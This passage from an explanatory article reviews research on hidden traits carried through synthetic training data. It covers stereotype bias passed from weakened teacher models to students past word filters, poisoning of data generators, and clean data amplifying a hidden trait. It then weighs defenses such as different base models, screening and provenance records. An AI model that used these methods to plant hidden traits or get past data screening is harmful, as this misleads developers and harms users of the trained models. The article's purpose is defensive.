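*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied traits that matter more than a favorite animal. The teachers were models with weakened safety training, and their instructions presented a stereotype as fact, for example that poor people are lazy. They wrote stories, code and mathematical solutions. A word filter and an LLM judge then removed every example that referred to the stereotyped group.

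The researchers tested students on BBQ, a benchmark whose questions include some with too little information to answer. A question might ask which of two people committed a crime when the text gives no clue, so the only correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is

bias score = tendency to choose the stereotype × (1 − accuracy) × 100

A model with a tendency of 0.5 and an accuracy of 60% would score 20. The table shows the average rise in the score across four stereotypes.

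| Student | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 16.4 | 5.5 |

These figures use the highest score each student reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the final effect. But the bias also appeared in free-form answers. For the stereotype about poor people, a GPT-4o judge rated 80.4% of a Llama student's answers as biased, up from 18.8%.

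Mathematical solutions had almost no effect; the largest rise was 2.5. Cho and colleagues suggest that mathematics leaves too little freedom in how things are expressed to carry a bias. But other traits did pass through mathematical reasoning in experiments by Cloud and colleagues and by Zhao and Zhong, so this result doesn't show that mathematical data is safe in general.

This seems less likely to happen by accident than through an attack. When a teacher with normal safety training wrote the data, students became slightly less biased. A weakened teacher without the stereotype instruction raised the score by only 4.7. But a developer who buys or downloads a dataset may not know which kind of teacher wrote it.

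Cho and colleagues also report that general ability changed by at most 0.12 percentage points on three benchmarks. Changes this small are hard to believe, because each of MBPP's 257 test problems is worth 0.39 points. The published numbers may be fractions, in which case the largest loss would be 12 points and ordinary testing would probably have revealed a problem.

### Poisoned generators

An attacker can also poison a generator by adding examples to its training data that make it misbehave on a chosen topic. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary poisoning rarely spreads to the synthetic data the generator writes. The poisoned models misbehaved reliably when asked about the chosen topic, but less than 0.1% of their synthetic data contained the poisoned content.

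The reason is that few requests are relevant to the poisoned topics, between 0.00% and 0.24% in four comparisons with public collections of requests. Adding more poisoned examples to the generator's training data doesn't change this, because the attacker doesn't control which requests the pipeline later sends. The paper also shows that attacks designed to spread through synthetic data can overcome this protection.

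The protection also depends on broad requests, and many agent pipelines are narrow. If someone poisoned a generator to praise one courier whenever delivery comes up, a general dataset would contain little of that praise, but a million conversations about returned kettles would contain a lot of it, because most of them would mention delivery. The experiments did not test a pipeline this narrow.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

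Mixing suspect data with clean data is not reliable protection either. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases in which clean data made a hidden trait stronger. In one test, 5,000 examples had no visible effect on a student by themselves. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the trait appeared in 72% of the student's answers to certain prompts. Testing a batch of data alone can therefore miss a hidden trait, so developers should also test a student trained on the final mixture.

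### One generator behind a million rows

A generator's traits, like its systematic errors, don't average out over more rows, because every row comes from the same source.

Suppose each row pushes the student toward a trait by a small average amount μ, with random variation σ from row to row. Over *n* rows, the pushes add up to *n*μ, while the random part grows only to about σ√*n*. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

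√*n* × μ/σ

If μ is a hundredth of σ, the ratio is 0.1 after 100 rows, 1 after 10,000 and 10 after a million. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows how a student could learn something that no reader could find in a single row.

Filtering visible content does little about this. A filter that discards half the rows without regard to the trait lowers the ratio by only 29%, and a faster pipeline soon replaces the missing rows. Adding agents doesn't help either if all of them, including the judge, run on the same model.

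The effect does not require fast data generation. Many of these experiments used only about 10,000 examples, which Matrix could have generated in less than three minutes at the rate of its largest dialogue test. A faster pipeline mainly lets a developer produce far more data from one generator before anyone tests a student.

The risk also depends on which model the developer trains on the data. In the simulated-society experiments by Tang, Pang and colleagues, the teacher and student shared a base model, the condition under which traits pass most easily. The FinePhrase students started from random parameters and learned from text generated by unrelated models, so the gradient argument doesn't apply to them.

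No study found so far measures these effects in a production-scale agent pipeline. The students in these experiments mostly trained on short texts, often just numbers, and none trained on long trajectories with tool calls. Trajectories give a generator more ways to express a trait, but they also contain tool results and other text that could weaken the signal. It isn't known which effect is larger.

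### Which defenses have evidence?

| Defense | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student with different base models | Usually weakens transfer a great deal | Some traits still pass |
| Several unrelated generators | No test found | Dilution can fail |
| Provenance records | No test of their effect found | A record doesn't reveal a trait |
| Screening data for a named bias | Flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets | The developer must know what to look for |
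| Testing the student | Finds traits under suitable prompts | Can miss related or conditional traits |

Using a different base model for the student is the best-supported protection. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, data from a Mistral teacher raised a Mistral student's bias by 19.3, while data from a Llama teacher raised it by 6.6. For an OLMo student, the same comparison showed a rise of 13.5 and a fall of 2.7. The protection is weaker for ordinary language than for numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects. Agent conversations are closer to that case than to numbers. A different base model also can't stop a student from copying a habit that is visible in the text.

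Using several unrelated generators would probably weaken any one model's hidden traits and might also increase diversity. But the generators have to differ in origin, not just in name, and Clarke and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a small share of bad data is harmless.

Data screening works best when the developer suspects a particular bias. Cho and colleagues measured how much more probable each dataset became when a model's instructions included the suspected stereotype, then compared this with the effect of 20 neutral statements. The method flagged none of the 12 clean datasets. It found all six datasets with the religious bias but only one of six with the gender bias. It also needs a reference model closely matched to the data.

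Tests of a student's behavior should use both the system prompt from training and the one planned for deployment, and should cover traits related to the teacher's. Comparing the student with a control student trained on similar data from a trusted generator makes small changes easier to notice.

Researchers are also developing tests that don't depend on asking the right question. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, compare a model's activations before and after training to reveal an acquired animal preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes LoRA makes to the student, without access to the training data. It is unclear how well either method would detect a subtle habit in a model trained on many kinds of data at once.

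Provenance records make the other defenses practical. The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations consider where models and training data came from, as well as how models behave. For each row, a pipeline would need to record the exact version of the generator, its base model and its full system prompt. The prompt matters because many of the teachers in these experiments were ordinary models with one added instruction. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that teachers with similar preferences differed greatly in how strongly they passed them on, depending on the documents used to train them. The record should therefore include the generator's own fine-tuning data where possible. If a trait later appears in a student, the developer can find every row from the suspect generator, including rows that look harmless, and train a new student without them.
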